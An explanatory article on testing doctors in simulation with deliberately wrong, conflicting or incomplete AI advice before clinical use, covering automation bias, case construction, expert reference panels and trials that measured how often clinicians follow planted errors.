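# Testing Clinicians with Wrong, Conflicting and Incomplete AI Advice in Simulation Before Clinical Use

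## What simulation testing is and why an AI's own accuracy is not enough

Simulation testing examines how doctors, nurses and students use an AI adviser before it is used in patient care. Participants work through realistic cases, receive advice from an AI or from researchers posing as one, and decide what they would do. Some of the advice is deliberately wrong. The researchers score each decision against a reference answer, which is the diagnosis or range of acceptable actions that experts set beforehand.

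In one trial from a study at Macquarie University in Australia, a medical student near the end of training reads a few lines on why a patient has come in and types a provisional diagnosis. The patient's chest X-ray then opens in an image viewer, beside a second viewer showing what the student believes are an AI's findings. The student enters a final diagnosis and answers questions about trust and mental effort. No AI produced the findings. Lyell, Lustig and colleagues (2023), in *Using Clinical Simulation to Evaluate AI-Enabled Decision Support*, prepared two sets for every case, one that fits the true diagnosis and one that points to a plausible condition the patient does not have. The student was randomly assigned to see one of the two sets or neither.

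Such a trial is informative because it compares the initial answer with the final one. In the Macquarie version, students saw the X-ray and the advice at the same time, so a student who changed their answer may have been responding to the X-ray rather than the advice. A cleaner design shows the whole case first, records the initial answer, and only then reveals the advice.

### Why a good AI does not guarantee good decisions

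Most evaluations of medical AI run the system on cases with established answers and count how often it is right. The best systems now do very well on this measure. In a 2026 paper in *Science*, whose abstract MedicalBrief reprinted, a language model outperformed physicians in every experiment, including one on second opinions for randomly selected emergency patients. The researchers still called for prospective trials.

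Such a score does not carry over to the clinician using the system, as an example with invented numbers shows. Out of 100 cases, the clinician alone gets 70 right, the AI alone gets 90 right, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 63 cases, both are wrong on 3, only the AI is right on 27, and only the clinician is right on 7. Suppose the clinician changes an answer only where the two disagree. With the same 90% accurate AI, a clinician who settles all 34 disagreements correctly gets 97 cases right, which is better than the AI alone, while one who rejects the AI's answer whenever it is right and accepts it whenever it is wrong gets 63 right, which is worse than having no AI.

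Two trials of language models come close to showing that an AI's own accuracy is not enough to predict how much it helps real physicians. In 2024, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave physicians access to an unmodified GPT-4. The physicians did not improve significantly, and they did worse than the model alone, which had a median score of 92%. In *From tool to teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) reused the same vignettes and scoring scheme but gave GPT-4 standing instructions to compare its own analysis with the physician's and comment on both. Alone, this version had a median score of 89.5%, slightly below the unmodified model's. The 70 physicians scored 82% when the AI answered after them and 85% when it answered first, against 75% with conventional resources. The trials used different physicians and graders, so the comparison is loose, but the AI's own score can hardly explain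 why only the second group improved.

The averages also do not show that some scores fell. Among physicians who answered first and then saw the AI's view, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. Everett and colleagues argue that a safety assessment needs to estimate how often such falls happen and how severe they are, and a test of the AI alone cannot measure either.

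AI assistance can also fail to help for the opposite reason, because clinicians give good advice too little weight. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School described a randomized study of 227 radiologists in a keynote summarised in *Third annual transplant AI symposium* (2026). The AI beat 78% of the radiologists on a standard measure of separating diseased from healthy cases. Its assistance still did not improve their performance on average, because they underweighted its output. Liu and colleagues pooled 52 studies of clinicians working with AI across medicine. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (2026) reports that clinician and AI together outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

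### Over-reliance, under-reliance and automation bias

Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice, as Rajpurkar's radiologists in effect did. In the invented example above, the clinician has 7 chances to over-rely and 27 to under-rely. A more accurate AI leaves fewer chances to over-rely and more to under-rely, so clinicians who resist its advice get more cases wrong overall, while each remaining AI error becomes harder to anticipate.

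Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking. The idea comes from aviation. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in simulated flights and described the bias as using automated cues in place of a vigilant search for information. It produces commission errors, in which people act on wrong output such as a false alarm, and omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

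Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes an example of the commission error in simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco. When the cockpit display showed a false engine fire warning, virtually all of the pilots shut down an engine, even though the experimenters had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of fire were available.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured both errors in 80 students on a simplified flying task. Half of them had a monitoring aid that prompted them about events. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students who had only the gauges. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although they knew that the gauges were always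 accurate and the aid was not. They still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for students without the aid. Evaluators who looked only at the total would have recommended the aid and missed the new errors that came with it.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, found the same two errors in a medical task. They asked 120 medical students to prescribe from lists that each contained one dangerous drug. Students missed the dangerous drug in 49% of scenarios with no alerts and in 8% with correct alerts. When the software raised no alert for the dangerous drug and flagged a safe one instead, students missed the danger in 78% of scenarios. They also withheld the safe drug in 64%, compared with 7% when there were no alerts. Students could open a drug reference with one click, and the researchers had told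 them to double-check against it.

Automation bias is closely related to complacency, a term Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues (2025) use for the assumption that a system is running smoothly, which leads its user to stop watching for problems. A newer concern is that language models make automation bias worse, because their fluent prose can sound more certain than the evidence justifies. This is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no study that had tested it directly.

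*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a systematic review, was the first broad attempt to count these errors in medicine. Goddard's doctoral thesis gives the fuller account, covering 74 studies selected from 13,821 papers in several fields. Four of the medical studies recorded clinicians' answers both before and after they consulted a computer, so harmful switches (from right to wrong) and helpful switches (from wrong to right) can be counted. Harmful switches occurred in 6%, 7%, 8% and 11% of cases. Where the thesis reports the benefits, they were larger. In the study with the 6% figure, 12% of cases went from wrong to right, and in the one with 7%, correct answers rose from 29% to 50%.

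These figures are often the first quoted on the subject, but they need careful interpretation. The four studies date from 1999 to 2006, so their tools were very different from current language models. In the study with the highest rate, physicians chose which electronic resources to consult, which is quite different from receiving a recommendation. The studies also had no control group for the switches, and some people change a right answer to a wrong one just by thinking longer. Goddard therefore left them out of her pooled analysis. She instead pooled four other studies, three on computer readings of heart tracings and one on checking drug infusion orders, all of which compared wrong computer output with none. Participants erred in 54% of cases with the wrong output and 42% without it. The pooled estimate was a 26% higher risk of a wrong decision, with a 95% confidence interval from 11%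 to 44%.

### The advice under test and its comparisons

Suppose a patient's X-ray shows a collapsed lung and two broken ribs. If the AI reports pneumonia, its advice is misleading, meaning it is wrong but looks like any other output. If the AI reports the collapsed lung to a doctor who has just written down asthma, its advice is correct but conflicting, and the doctor has to give up a first impression to benefit from it. If the AI reports the collapsed lung but not the broken ribs, its advice is correct but incomplete. The AI may also abstain, openly withholding a prediction and leaving the decision to the clinician.

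Misleading advice reveals over-reliance on the AI, and correct advice that conflicts with the clinician's own judgment reveals under-reliance. Incomplete advice mostly tests for omission errors, because nothing on the screen is false and the clinician has to notice what is missing. The same correct advice can contradict one clinician and confirm another's view, so researchers need to record each clinician's initial answer to know whether the advice conflicted with it.

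These results mean little without comparisons, such as how clinicians perform with no advice. In the chest X-ray study by Lyell and colleagues, 34 students each diagnosed nine cases, three with correct advice, three with incorrect advice and three with a message that decision support was unavailable. They were right 81% of the time with correct advice, 60% with none and 49% with incorrect advice. About half the diagnoses were wrong after incorrect advice, but 40% were wrong with no advice, so only the difference of 11 percentage points can be attributed to the bad advice.

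The simulation has to include correct advice because otherwise a participant who rejected everything would get a perfect score for resisting errors, even though they would get no benefit from a good AI. Some of the correct advice should also agree with what the clinician already thinks. If the AI always disagreed with participants, they would soon learn to treat any advice as a sign that they had made a mistake or that the researchers were testing them, which they could not infer from advice on a real ward.

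The X-ray study is weak evidence about medical students. Its 34 participants each diagnosed three cases per condition, for a total of 102 diagnoses in each, and the paper reports no confidence intervals or significance tests. Half of the advice was wrong, which is probably far more than any hospital would accept from a working system, and the students had been told only that it was "occasionally" incorrect. The paper presents the study as a demonstration that the method is feasible, and the study does show this. Two medical students ran it as a research project on an online platform for behavioural experiments, and a radiologist validated the cases and reference answers.

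### Between past records and live patients

New drugs go through laboratory work, small trials, large trials and then monitoring after release. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar path for medical AI. Developers first test the system on existing data. They may then run it in silent or "shadow" mode, in which clinicians don't see its predictions about current patients. Small-scale live use comes next, followed by large comparative trials and long-term monitoring.

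Simulation with clinicians has no stage of its own in that scheme, but it fits naturally before early live use. *TRIAGE* (2026) points out that tests on past records can overestimate how reliable a system will be amid time pressure, interruptions and missing information. Silent mode partly corrects this by using current patients and the hospital's own data. Neither method can show how clinicians rely on the advice, because no clinician acts on it. In live use clinicians see the advice, but a bad decision can harm a patient. Simulation lets clinicians respond to the advice without putting patients at risk.

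Because a simulation involves no real patients, researchers can plant errors in the AI's advice. Deliberately giving doctors false results about real patients would put those patients at risk, and *Using simulated clinical decision-making to evaluate the benefits of AI tools* (Lyell, Susanto and Magrabi, 2025) describes such tests as neither feasible nor ethical in clinical settings. Waiting for natural errors is a poor alternative because a good AI makes few of them, each concerns a different patient, and the right answer may not emerge for weeks, if at all. In a simulation, fifty doctors can face the same error in the same case, while others see that case with correct advice or none.

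Lyell and colleagues show what simulation can measure by using a chain of events that links software to a patient's health. A clinician uses the system, receives information from it, makes a decision, perhaps changes the treatment, and the patient perhaps does better. In a simulation, researchers can vary the information and observe the decision and the intended treatment, but they cannot observe the patient's outcome, so they judge decisions against guidelines or expert opinion. Lyell and colleagues therefore present simulation as a complement to clinical studies, not a replacement. They add that a simulation need only capture the essence of the task, provided participants have the information and tools they would expect at work.

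Few developers seem to take this step. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (2026), a systematic review, found that one of 20 studies had used simulation before live deployment. The review focused on real-world implementation, so it probably left out simulations of tools that were never deployed. The one study, by Fujimori and colleagues, tested software that predicts aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. The model scored 0.901 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect discrimination. Fourteen physicians from two Japanese emergency departments tried it on vignettes and were generally positive, but they worried that it would tire them with alerts, bias their diagnoses and disrupt their work.

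## Writing ambiguous but scorable cases and assembling the set

A case for this kind of test has to be hard enough that advice could change a competent clinician's mind, yet clear enough that researchers can defend a reference answer. Hardly anyone would follow wrong advice about an obvious case, and researchers cannot defend a reference answer when experts are evenly split.

Researchers first identify the decision the AI will support, because it determines what they ask participants. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) studied a tool that estimates why a hospital patient is short of breath. The 259 clinicians rated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting narrowing of the airways) were each contributing, then chose among antibiotics, diuretics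 and steroids. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) tested advice on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. All the patients had sepsis, so asking for a diagnosis would have missed the harm the tool could do. The study instead asked 19 intensive care physicians for doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure.

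### Real records and written cases

Jabbour and colleagues drew their cases from the records of 121 consecutive patients admitted to one academic hospital with respiratory failure between August and November 2017. They chose 45 who, as a group, were about as difficult to diagnose as the full 121 and had a mix of diseases that resembled national figures. A physician shortened each history and examination and added the chest X-ray and laboratory results. Real cases keep the unresolved details of practice, and researchers can run a working AI on them and use the errors it actually makes. But researchers cannot choose which cases the AI gets wrong, and the true diagnosis may be in doubt.

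Writing a case from scratch gives more control. In *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses* (Staal, Alsma and colleagues, 2024), an internist wrote 12 cases, each with one correct diagnosis and one plausible wrong one. Each case included findings that fit each diagnosis, chosen so that together they favoured the correct one. An emergency physician checked the cases by diagnosing them independently. In one case, a 32-year-old woman has pain that began around the navel and is moving to the lower right of the abdomen. She has vomited, and her blood tests show mild inflammation. These findings fit appendicitis, but she is also having fertility treatment, which raises the risk of a twisted ovary, the correct diagnosis.

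Records of doctors' past mistakes are the best source of tempting wrong answers. *Characteristics of Disease-Specific and Generic Diagnostic Pitfalls* lists 661 disease-specific pitfalls, collected from incident reports, malpractice claims, hospital case reviews and focus groups. In the trial exam for eye doctors described in *Assessment of Diagnostic Skills in Specialist Examinations Should Include Lessons Learnt*, four of the 11 patients had findings that specialists had missed or nearly missed. The examiners worked out what had misled those specialists and reproduced it.

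A pilot can supply the same information. In *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology*, physicians gave 13 wrong diagnoses for a patient with primary aldosteronism, a hormonal cause of high blood pressure, and eight were ordinary high blood pressure. Misleading advice on that case should therefore name ordinary high blood pressure. If the AI suggested a disease that no physician would have considered, participants would reject it easily and look more vigilant than they are.

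One objection to all such cases is that clinicians may not treat patients the way they answer on paper. Sheringham, Kuhn and Burt (2021), in *The use of experimental vignette studies to identify drivers of variations*, cite validation studies in which clinicians' choices on vignettes matched their stated intentions and behaviour more closely than medical records did, partly because busy doctors under-record what they do. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, checked this more directly by linking Danish family doctors' answers to national registers. Doctors who prescribed more antibiotics in the vignettes worked in clinics that prescribed more to comparable patients. This is good evidence that vignettes detect real differences between clinicians, but weaker evidence that an error rate on vignettes will equal the error rate on a ward.

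### Reference answers for uncertain cases

A case can be ambiguous because several diagnoses overlap or because the patient has more than one. Jabbour and colleagues handled both by scoring each disease separately. At least four physicians read each patient's record and independently rated how likely pneumonia, heart failure and COPD each were to be causing the breathlessness, from 1 (likely) to 4 (unlikely). The researchers averaged the ratings and used 2.5 as the cutoff, so a patient could have any combination of the three, or none. A participant who treats the pneumonia but misses the heart failure is then scored right on the first and wrong on the second, which a single right-or-wrong mark would hide.

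Treatment decisions often have no single right answer. Nagendran and colleagues had no gold standard for the correct dose in sepsis, so they classified the AI's recommendations, rather than the physicians' answers, as safe or unsafe. They counted extreme overdoses and underdoses as unsafe. In a pilot with doctors from their critical care research group, agreement with these labels was 93%. Extreme doses make scoring easy, but they probably also make bad advice easier to spot. The researchers accept that their results may not hold for borderline recommendations.

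*Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) describes a method educators use for cases on which experts legitimately differ. In a script concordance test, the examinee reads a short scenario, a possible diagnosis or treatment and one new finding, then marks on a five-point scale how much the finding strengthens or weakens the case for that option. A panel of experienced clinicians takes the same test. The credit for an answer is the number of panel members who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. If 15 members choose "−2", two choose "−1" and one chooses "0", those answers earn 1, 0.13 and 0.07, and the other two earn nothing. The same formula could score treatment plans in a simulation.

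For high-stakes tests, Fournier and colleagues recommend about 15 panel members and report little gain beyond 20. The choice of members also affects scores, possibly enough to decide whether someone passes. In *Impact of panelists' experience on script concordance test scores of medical students*, 985 students had a median score of 69.1 against a panel of 20 residents, 67.1 against less experienced physicians and 65.4 against experienced ones.

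Huang and colleagues used cases with no true diagnosis. Their 372 doctors estimated the probability of a urinary tract infection, saw a positive or negative result from an AI tool or a familiar dipstick test, and estimated again. The researchers told them that the result had a sensitivity of 80% (it is positive in 80% of infected patients) and a specificity of 60% (it is negative in 60% of uninfected ones). The correct second estimate can be calculated from these figures and the doctor's first estimate using Bayes' rule. For a doctor who starts at 50%, a positive result should raise the estimate to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or 67%, and a negative one should lower it to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6), or 25%. This method measures how well doctors use the advice, but not whether they would have treated the patient correctly.

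### Running an expert panel

Most case sets depend on a panel, and researchers often describe theirs poorly. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, reviewed 81 studies and found that 83% left out key information about how the panel worked. Among those that gave the panel's size, 46% had used only two members, which is few for diagnoses that need a panel because they are not straightforward.

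The panel should settle the answer before it sees the AI's advice. Otherwise the advice can influence the answer key used to score the clinicians who receive it, a problem known as incorporation bias. Withholding a test's result can deprive the panel of real information, so Bertens and colleagues suggest staged unblinding, in which the panel decides first without the result and then with it. When researchers have made up the advice, the panel loses no information by not seeing it.

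Members should also record their own views before they discuss a case. In *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies*, three experts assessed 11 patients with suspected neurodegenerative disease. Average agreement rose from 52% before discussion to 94% after it, but the experts' confidence, which averaged 85%, did not rise. Some of the increase in agreement may come from better reasoning and some from deference. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* warns about the influence of "strong personalities" in such meetings.

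The individual ratings show which cases are too contested to mark right or wrong. *Evaluation of Situational Judgment Tests in student selection in Indonesia* describes a test that kept an item only if at least 70% of reviewers chose the same side of the scale, which removed 176 of 588 items. *The problem with the 'truth'*, a paper on diagnosing endometriosis, proposes keeping the spread of expert opinion as the answer instead of forcing a consensus. For a test of wrong advice, the agreement threshold seems safer, because if a third of the panel would have agreed with the "misleading" advice, a participant who follows it has not clearly made a mistake.

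### Piloting and difficulty

Pilot participants should resemble the future users but take no part in the main test. Jabbour and colleagues tried their cases on 15 internal medicine physicians and revised them until the physicians consistently agreed that each case contained enough information for a diagnosis. Staal and colleagues piloted theirs with five doctors in three rounds. Some cases can be removed before the pilot. For *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, three physicians cut 54 candidate cases to 30 after flagging those that were too simple or too rare.

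The most important number from a pilot is how often clinicians get the case right without advice. If 95 of 100 clinicians solve a case unaided, correct advice can help only five, and the other 95 are probably too sure of their answer for wrong advice to change it. If only ten solve it, there is almost nobody for wrong advice to mislead. Accuracy of around 60% or 70% leaves room for correct advice to help and wrong advice to mislead.

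Correct answers may also be lucky guesses. A guess about whether to treat has a 50% chance of being right, and a clinician who abandons a lucky guess after bad advice has not given up a sound judgment. In the breathlessness study, unaided treatment decisions were right 62% of the time for the conditions on which the AI tended to be wrong. If clinicians either knew the answer or guessed at random, they would have known it only 24% of the time. Real clinicians don't decide this way, but the calculation shows how little knowledge a score in the low sixties can represent on a yes-or-no question.

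Difficulty varied widely across Staal and colleagues' cases. All the residents recognised toxic megacolon, a dangerous swelling of the colon, when the suggestion was correct, compared with 20% when it was wrong. Only 11% diagnosed alcoholic hepatitis, whether the suggestion was correct or wrong, so that case is almost no use for measuring the effect of advice. Only nine or ten residents saw each version. None saw a case without a suggestion, so the difficulty of the cases without advice is unknown.

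A writer can make an easy case harder by removing a finding that separates the two diagnoses, or by strengthening one that fits the wrong diagnosis. Either change may alter the right answer, so the panel has to look at the case again.

Kopka and Feufel (2024), in *Statistical refinement of patient-centered case vignettes for digital health research*, used statistics to prune a set of 45 cases. They removed cases that nobody solved and cases that were solved more often by those who did worse on the other cases. They then kept the most predictive cases within each group of symptoms, so that common complaints stayed common in the set. This cut the set by 40%, and scores on the short set correlated strongly with scores on the full one, though partly because the full set contains the short one. The best cases for laypeople also differed from the best cases for symptom-checking apps, so a set refined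 on one group needs a new pilot before researchers use it on clinicians.

### An invented case of breathlessness

The following patient is invented. A 74-year-old woman with known heart failure comes to the emergency department after three days of worsening breathlessness. She sleeps propped on three pillows and has a cough with yellow sputum. She has not taken her diuretic tablets since falling ill. She has never smoked. Her temperature is 38.3°C, pulse 104, blood pressure 142/84 and breathing rate 26 a minute, and her oxygen saturation is 89% on room air. Her neck veins are raised, her ankles are swollen, and there are crackles at the bases of both lungs, louder on the right. Her white cell count and C-reactive protein, both markers of inflammation, are high. Her NT-proBNP, a marker of strain on the heart, is about five times its level when she was last well. The X-ray shows a large heart,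 a little fluid around both lungs and a hazy patch at the lower right that could be infection or fluid.

The missed tablets, neck veins and heart marker point to heart failure, and the fever, sputum and inflammation point to pneumonia. The hazy patch fits either. Four panel members rate pneumonia 2, 2, 1 and 3 (average 2.0), heart failure 1, 1, 2 and 1 (average 1.25), and COPD 4, 4, 4 and 3 (average 3.75). Only pneumonia and heart failure average below the dividing line of 2.5, so the reference answer is both together, even though one member doubted the pneumonia. The panel requires oxygen, antibiotics and an intravenous diuretic. It accepts any antibiotic that local guidelines allow, and the two drugs can be given in either order, but it rules out a large volume of intravenous fluid, which could flood her lungs.

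In a pilot with 20 clinicians, 12 name both conditions, six name only heart failure and two name only pneumonia. Unaided accuracy is 60%, so the case can stay in the set.

| Type of advice | Clinician's initial answer | AI's message | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | Both conditions; antibiotics and diuretic | "Pneumonia and heart failure likely. Give antibiotics and an intravenous diuretic." | Keep the plan |
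| Misleading | Both conditions; antibiotics and diuretic | "Pneumonia likely, heart failure unlikely. Give antibiotics and one litre of intravenous fluid." | Keep the antibiotics and diuretic; refuse the fluid |
| Correct but conflicting | Heart failure only; diuretic | "Pneumonia and heart failure likely. Give antibiotics and an intravenous diuretic." | Look again at the fever, sputum and blood tests; add antibiotics |
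| Incomplete | Both conditions; antibiotics and diuretic | "Pneumonia likely. Give antibiotics." | Accept the antibiotics and still give the diuretic |

The same message agrees with some clinicians and conflicts with others, depending on their initial judgment, so researchers can randomly assign correct, misleading or incomplete advice but not conflict. They can only choose cases that a fair number of clinicians in the pilot initially got wrong. The misleading and incomplete messages differ by only a few words. The incomplete message leaves out heart failure, while the misleading one calls it unlikely and recommends fluid, which could kill the patient.

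### Balancing and ordering the set

A test needs more than one such case, because success on one clinical problem is a poor guide to success on the next. Fournier and colleagues suggest about 20 cases with three questions each for a one-hour test. Sheringham and colleagues say a study should present each factor it varies in several forms. With only one piece of misleading advice, researchers could not tell whether clinicians follow wrong advice in general or were misled by that particular sentence.

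The share of wrong advice has to balance realism against the number of errors each participant sees. If the AI errs on one case in ten, a participant with ten cases will see one error on average, and many will see none. Researchers can keep the error rate low if they use very large sets. *Development of an artificial intelligence bacteremia prediction model* used 1,000 real patients, 12% of whom had bacteria in the blood, and each of its 20 physicians judged 100 of them. Most studies raise the error rate instead. *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* reports a January 2021 trial at Dokkyo Medical University in Japan in which the AI's list of ten possible diagnoses lacked the right one in eight of 16 cases. So many errors may teach participants to distrust the tool more than they would at work. At the other extreme,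 every AI output was correct in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of collapsed lungs on X-rays, so it could not assess automation bias, as its researchers acknowledge.

Wrong advice must also not fall only on the hardest cases, because then nobody can tell whether the advice or the case caused the mistakes. Rotating the advice across groups of clinicians solves this. With four cases and four groups, the first group might get correct advice on case A, misleading advice on B, incomplete advice on C and none on D. Each other group gets the same sequence shifted by one more case, so every case appears with every kind of advice and with none. Staal and colleagues used a simple version with two groups, who received correct suggestions on opposite halves of the set.

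Rotation works only with advice that researchers write themselves. A real AI makes its errors on particular patients, whose cases may be hard for people too. Researchers who use a real AI's advice therefore need unaided answers to the same cases, either from a separate group or from the same clinicians before they see the advice.

| Study | Cases seen by each clinician | Reference answer | Wrong advice | Advice rotated across cases? | Unaided comparison |
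|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | 9 of 45, from real patients | Averaged ratings of at least four physicians | At least one doubtful prediction in 3 of 6 AI cases | No, the model's own errors | First three cases |
| Staal and colleagues | 12, written | Internist's intended diagnosis, confirmed by a second doctor | 6 of 12, presented as a colleague's | Yes, two groups | None |
| Nagendran and colleagues | 6, written | Safe or unsafe dose | 2 of 6 | Yes | Initial dose |
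| Huang and colleagues | 6 in the main stage, written | Bayes' rule | None defined; positive or negative at random | Yes | Initial probability |
| *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* | 16, from real patients | Confirmed diagnosis, accepted among up to three answers | 8 of 16 | No, the AI's own errors | Separate group |
| *Development of an artificial intelligence bacteremia prediction model* | 100 of 1,000, from real patients | Bacteria in the blood or not | Whatever the model got wrong | No, the model's own errors | Initial probability |

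Random order spreads the effects of practice and fatigue across the cases, but two look-alike cases should not appear one after the other. *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* describes how recent experience of one disease can lead doctors to misdiagnose a later patient who has a different disease with similar features. The first look-alike case may therefore cause an error in the second that researchers blame on the AI.

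One reason to start with correct advice is that an early unsafe recommendation could undermine clinicians' confidence in everything that follows. Nagendran and colleagues therefore always made the first recommendation safe and varied the positions of the unsafe ones after that. The first case then serves partly as a warm-up, so researchers should not compare it directly with later ones. Jabbour and colleagues put their three cases without AI first. This kept the AI from influencing the unaided answers, but it also meant that clinicians always had more practice, and perhaps less patience, when they reached the cases with AI.

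Participants should not know what the researchers are looking for. Huang and colleagues did not mention AI in their invitation. Staal and colleagues asked participants afterwards whether they had guessed the study's purpose, and none had.

Some designs test the same clinician with and without the AI, which requires either two matched sets of cases or the same set twice. Matched sets should be equally difficult and cover a similar mix of diseases, but neither should reveal answers to the other. The protocol in *Clinical evidence continuous medical education* illustrates this problem with a heart disease set that stresses good diabetes control and another set that tests diabetes care. Using the same cases twice avoids matching, but clinicians may remember them, so researchers leave a gap of weeks between sessions (a washout period) and reshuffle the order. A striking case probably needs a longer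 gap than a routine one. No gap helps if participants learn the answers between sessions, so researchers have to withhold feedback until the end.

Repeats can also happen by accident. Jabbour and colleagues designed their allocation so that nobody would see a patient twice, but discovered after the study that some clinicians had seen the same patient first without the AI and later with it. They repeated the analysis without the second encounters, and the results did not change.

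## Misleading advice: how errors are planted and how often clinicians follow them

Once the cases are ready, researchers have to decide what the AI will get wrong. This choice matters because clinicians need different things to catch different errors. The table below gives examples for the invented 74-year-old woman from the previous section, who has both pneumonia and heart failure. Every message in it would delay or harm her care.

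| Planted error | AI's message | How a clinician could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis, fairly obvious | "Flare-up of COPD likely. Give steroids and inhalers." | Notice that she has never smoked and that little else suggests COPD |
| Wrong diagnosis, plausible | "Pneumonia likely, heart failure unlikely. Give antibiotics." | Weigh the neck veins, swollen ankles and missed tablets against the fever |
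| Wrong evidence | "NT-proBNP is unchanged since she was last well, so her heart is not the cause." | Open the blood results, which show a fivefold rise |
| Wrong next step | "Pneumonia and heart failure likely. Wait for a CT scan before treating." | Know that she needs treatment now |
| Unsafe dose | "Pneumonia and heart failure likely. Give antibiotics and 400 mg of intravenous furosemide." | Know that a usual first dose of this diuretic is about a tenth as large |

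Anyone who opens the blood results can see that the AI has misreported the heart marker, so a clinician who repeats the error probably did not check, which is a clear example of automation bias. But nothing in the chart contradicts the AI's furosemide dose, so a new doctor who accepts it may have read the whole chart and not known the usual dose. Researchers who want to measure checking should plant errors that the chart contradicts. If they also want to know whether the AI is safe for junior staff, they need some errors that take clinical knowledge to catch.

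A planted error also has to be plausible enough that a clinician might follow it. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave physicians chest X-rays with written advice, and for each wrong diagnosis they made up X-ray findings that would support it if true. Six radiologists who had not chosen the cases then checked that both the right and the wrong advice were believable. Two of the eight cases relied on places where readers often miss disease, such as behind the heart and at the very top of the lungs. In both cases, physicians were much more accurate with right advice than with wrong advice.

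### Wrong reasons, stated confidence and real mistakes

Researchers can leave the recommendation alone and falsify only the reasons for it. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a test, with 10 cases. Clinicians chose an insulin dose first without help, then with the AI's dose, and then with the same dose and an explanation. The researchers created the faulty explanations by randomly shuffling the contributions to the dose attributed to the patient's features. Experts checked that no shuffled explanation fit a rare but real situation, and the clinicians did not know that anything was wrong.

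A flawed explanation can harm clinicians' performance even when the AI's answer is correct. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each read 80 chest X-rays, some with no explanation of the AI's answer and others with a heat map, a written explanation or both. Written explanations alone led to over-reliance on the AI. When a correct answer came with an explanation full of mistakes, readers performed worse. A test that plants only wrong conclusions would miss this problem.

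The simulation should display the AI's confidence the way the real tool does, because clinicians are probably less likely to check a wrong diagnosis shown with 95% confidence than the same diagnosis shown with 55%. Gaube and colleagues found that physicians often relied on wrong advice but felt less confident when they did. They suggest that a tool that shows its uncertainty could help at those moments, because the physician is already uneasy.

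Researchers wrote most of the errors described here. This lets them control the subject, severity and number of errors, but the errors may not resemble the mistakes a model makes by itself. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* collects real mistakes by generating medical conversations with language models, extracting the mistakes, reducing each to a single question and answer, and having doctors validate the result. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* instead used GPT-4's output unedited, in an experiment in which 101 radiologists made 2,020 assessments.

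Real mistakes go out of date as models change. A hospital may learn little from GPT-4's errors about a model released two years later, whose errors are likely to be fewer and harder to spot. A reasonable compromise is to collect recent mistakes from the model under test, classify them, and write errors of the same kinds into cases with a firm reference answer.

### GPT-4o with errors in half the cases

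Between June and August 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested how doctors in Pakistan responded to errors planted in a language model's advice. The trial appeared first as a preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, and later in *NEJM AI*. All 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to work through six written cases.

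Lahore University of Management Sciences' trial *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* let half of its physicians read GPT-4o's unaltered recommendations for all six cases. The other half could read recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors in three cases. According to the trial's registry record, the errors were meant to be subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should have been able to identify them. Physicians did not have to use the AI and could also consult conventional reference sources. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the AI.

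Under the scoring plan in Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the physicians listed three possible diagnoses for each case, the findings for and against each one, their top choice and up to three next steps. Each part earned points, with partial credit for partly correct answers. Three physicians scored the responses without knowing which group each came from.

The group with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. Accuracy of the top-choice diagnosis was also lower with planted errors, at 76.1% compared with 90.5%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

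The loss from a single planted error was larger than 14 points, since that figure is an average over all six cases and three of them had sound advice in both groups. If the errors affected only the cases they appeared in, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. It was presumably larger among physicians who opened the advice, since nearly a third of participants did not consult the AI.

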